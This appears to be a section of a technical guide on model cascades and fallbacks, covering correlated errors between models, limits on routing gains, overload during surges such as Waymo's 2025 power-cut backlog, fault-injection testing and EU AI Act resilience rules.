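Suppose the first model fails on 10% of inputs and the second on 5%. If their errors are independent, both fail on 0.5% of inputs. If every failure of the second model coincides with one of the first, both fail on 5%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between:

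P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 when they are independent.

| Correlation | Both models fail | Second model is right where the first fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 95% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 78% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 71% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5.0% | 50% |

The last column gives the second model's accuracy on deferred inputs if the cascade defers exactly the first model's mistakes. Even with this perfect deferral rule, a second model that is 95% accurate overall can have an accuracy as low as 50% on the deferred inputs.

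A disturbance can create this correlation by itself. Suppose a tenth of the inputs are foggy. The first model fails on 5% of clear inputs and 55% of foggy ones, and the second on 2% and 32%. Their overall failure rates are still 10% and 5%. If their errors are independent within each kind of weather, both models fail on 1.85% of all inputs, almost four times the 0.5% obtained by multiplying the overall rates. About 95% of these joint failures happen in fog, which is a good reason to measure failure rates separately for each disturbance.

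Software engineers discovered a similar problem decades ago. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested a method in which several people write the same program independently and the system uses the majority's answer. Working from one specification, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran every version on a million random test cases.

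The programs were very reliable, and 23 of them were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a wrong result when the computer rounds the numbers. In the early analysis, the shared faults all involved programs from both universities, so contact between classmates can't easily explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They conclude only that the method may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990)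 concluded that minor differences in how people develop the programs would do little to reduce shared faults.

Language models share errors too. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether fixed claims were true, and read each model's judgement from its internal activity. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet both models accepted a false claim almost as often in different-family pairs (8.9% of the time) as in same-family pairs (9.8%). With another way of reading the judgements, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

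The formula helps to explain this. In the example above, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint failures from 2.9% to 2.2%. Cutting the second model's failure rate from 5% to 3% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces them about as much, to 2.1%. An engineer who chooses a less accurate expert because it comes from another company could easily end up with more joint failures.

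Some systems defer when two models disagree, so they can miss an error when both models give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Agreement between two strong models is therefore weaker evidence of a right answer than it would be if their errors were independent.

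### A limit on what switching can achieve

Figures for pairs of models can miss failures that a larger group shares. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose four types of question are equally common, and compare two invented groups of three models:

| Question type | Models that fail in group 1 | Models that fail in group 2 |
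|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both groups, each model fails on half of the questions and each pair of models fails together on a quarter, as expected if their errors were independent. But all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in group 1 and on none in group 2.

A router, vote or cascade can't choose a right answer that no model has given. If no model correctly answers a share β of the questions, the system's accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. Chen graded 67 models from 21 providers on a set of mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems. The rate predicted from pairwise correlations was 2.3%. All the models failed on only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

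An engineer can estimate this limit before building anything by grading all the candidate models on the same few hundred questions and finding the share that every model gets wrong. If that share is 5% and the best single model is 93% accurate, switching between models can add at most two percentage points.

The actual gain from routing is often much smaller than the possible gain. On a mixture of tests, the best of 15 models was 92.3% accurate, and a perfect router would have reached 96.7%. Chen's trained router captured about 9% of that 4.4-point gain, which could be due to chance. When Chen asked a language model to choose a model based on descriptions of each one's strengths, it picked the best overall model every time, so accuracy didn't improve.

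Designers should calculate the limit for each severity of corruption, since heavy corruption can lower it a lot. In the noisiest CIFAR-100 test described earlier, each model was less than 10% accurate, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have scored below 20%. Abstention and coarser answers can get around the limit because the system doesn't have to return one of the models' original answers. Adding a model that uses a different sensor can raise the limit.

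### When many inputs need the expert at once

The expert also needs enough capacity to handle many deferrals at once, because disturbances tend to affect many inputs together. For example, one bank of fog can cover every camera in a city.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a second and normally defers 10% of them to a large model that can handle 200 a second. Fog raises the deferral rate to 30%. The large model now receives 300 requests a second, so its queue grows by 100 every second. After a minute, 6,000 requests are waiting and a new one takes 30 seconds to reach the front. After ten minutes, the queue holds 60,000 requests and the wait is five minutes. If the fog lifts at that point, the model has only 100 requests a second of spare capacity, so it needs another ten minutes to clear the backlog.

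On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they go. A spike in these requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the traffic jams. Waymo paused the service, had the cars pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

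Waymo said at a later city hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency services. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each request for confirmation may well have been a sensible precaution. Waymo had introduced these requests early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. It is now giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Waymo is therefore lowering the deferral rate instead of only adding staff.

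### Caps, priorities and time limits

The simplest protection against overload is a cap on deferral. If the large model can handle 200 requests a second, the system defers at most 200 a second and gives the rest the next best response. At the recycling plant, an item over the cap under light dust would go to the infrared model and cost 3.2 cents instead of 2.6. If items can queue for the large model instead, falling back is better once waiting adds more than the 0.6-cent difference to the cost of deferral.

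With a cap, the system has to choose which inputs to defer. It should prefer those where deferral would help most, which are not always the first to arrive or the ones with the lowest confidence. The requests can also depend on each other. Stanford CIS points out that some of the stuck Waymo cars were blocking others, so clearing the jam might have required freeing particular cars first. This is hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

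Requests also need a time limit. Suppose users of the foggy service give up after 10 seconds. If the system answers requests in order and the wait is 30 seconds, every answer arrives too late, and the large model runs at full capacity without helping anyone. The queue should hold no more than 10 seconds × 200 requests per second = 2,000 requests, and the system should give any others a quicker response instead of queuing them.

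Retries add much more load when many attempts fail. If a share f of all attempts fails and the system tries each request up to three times, 1,000 requests produce 1,000 × (1 + f + f²) attempts. That is 1,110 attempts when 10% fail and 2,440 when 80% fail, so retries add the most load when the service has the least capacity to spare. A limit on total retries, such as 10% of normal traffic, caps this extra load.

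Retries should sometimes be allowed. Polleti and colleagues describe surges in requests to Trustly's fraud models on American football weekends, when a few requests can take much longer than the rest. Moving all traffic to a fallback at those times would lower accuracy for many payments that the main model could still handle in time. Polleti and colleagues note that the right time limits and number of retries are hard to determine, and suggest evaluating them with simulations.

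Another option is to use a smaller expert during a surge, as Bing's controller does when it moves to lighter processing. Suppose the same chips can run either the large model at 200 requests a second or a medium-sized one at 800. To handle 300 requests a second, the system could send 150 to each. The large model would use 75% of the available time and the medium one about 19%, so no queue would form. Engineers should load both models beforehand, because loading one during a surge would delay requests.

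### Testing the switch

Engineers can test a switch by causing the disturbance on purpose, which is called fault injection. At the recycling plant, they could put a dusty cover over the lens, unplug the infrared sensor or slow down the larger model. They would then check whether the system selects the right response, how long it takes and whether the answers are as accurate as expected. Some tests should combine two faults, because a backup may depend on something that the first fault also affects.

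The tests also need realistic load. A test with one car at one dark traffic light would not have revealed Waymo's backlog, and even the smaller power cuts did not reveal it. For the foggy service, engineers could replay normal traffic with 30% of requests deferred and watch the queue for longer than they expect the fog to last.

Normal traffic is a poor test of a rarely used fallback. Trustly's built-in model handles fewer than one in ten million payments, so at five million payments a month it would run less than once every two months on average.

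Using the fallback regularly on a small share of inputs solves this. If the recycling plant sent 0.1% of its clean-lens items to the infrared model, it would lose about $24 a day on a million items and get 1,000 fallback answers. Having a worker check them all would cost another $60. A sample of 1,000 is enough to measure an error rate of 15% to within about two percentage points, so the plant would probably notice a faulty sensor within a day. If acting on the fallback's answers would be dangerous, the system can run the fallback in the background and only record its answers.

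Test reports should show accuracy, deferral rate and cost together at each severity. Mitra and colleagues argue that engineers should judge a cascade's accuracy, stability and deferral together, although they measured emissions only on clean images. The next table uses invented results to show why, for a service with 1,000 requests a second and models that cost 1 and 10 units.

| Input | Cascade accuracy | Large model's accuracy on all inputs | Deferral rate | Cost per input | Requests to large model |
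|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 91% | 10% | 2 units | 100 a second |
| Mildly corrupted | 84% | 86% | 30% | 4 units | 300 a second |
| Severely corrupted | 55% | 72% | 15% | 2.5 units | 150 a second |

On mildly corrupted inputs, the cascade is nearly as accurate as the large model, but it sends that model more requests than it can handle. On severely corrupted inputs, cost and load look normal because the small model is answering requests it should defer. More deferral would help here because the large model is more accurate on these inputs. If its accuracy were also 55%, the engineers would need a different fallback.

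### Backup plans under the EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act will soon require high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers may achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans" (European Commission, *Article 15*).

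The law therefore requires resilience but doesn't require a second model. *Recital 75* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation, so abstaining could be enough in some systems. Article 15 also requires providers to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but it doesn't specifically require them to state accuracy under each disturbance.

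These rules don't apply yet. An amendment signed in July 2026 sets their start date at December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply.

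Guidance from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, illustrates what compliance could involve. In one example, a system that ranks employees for promotion lacks information about some of them, so it alerts staff to the missing data and produces an alternative ranking with estimated values. For a system that assesses complaints to the police, the guidance suggests running copies in several data centres.

AESIA also recommends alerting the people responsible when a system's robustness is at risk, and shutting the system down automatically if nobody responds within a safe time. Automatic shutdown suits a promotion system because the decision can wait. A driverless car that stops at a dark junction when nobody answers can block an ambulance, so its fail-safe plan also has to move it out of the way.
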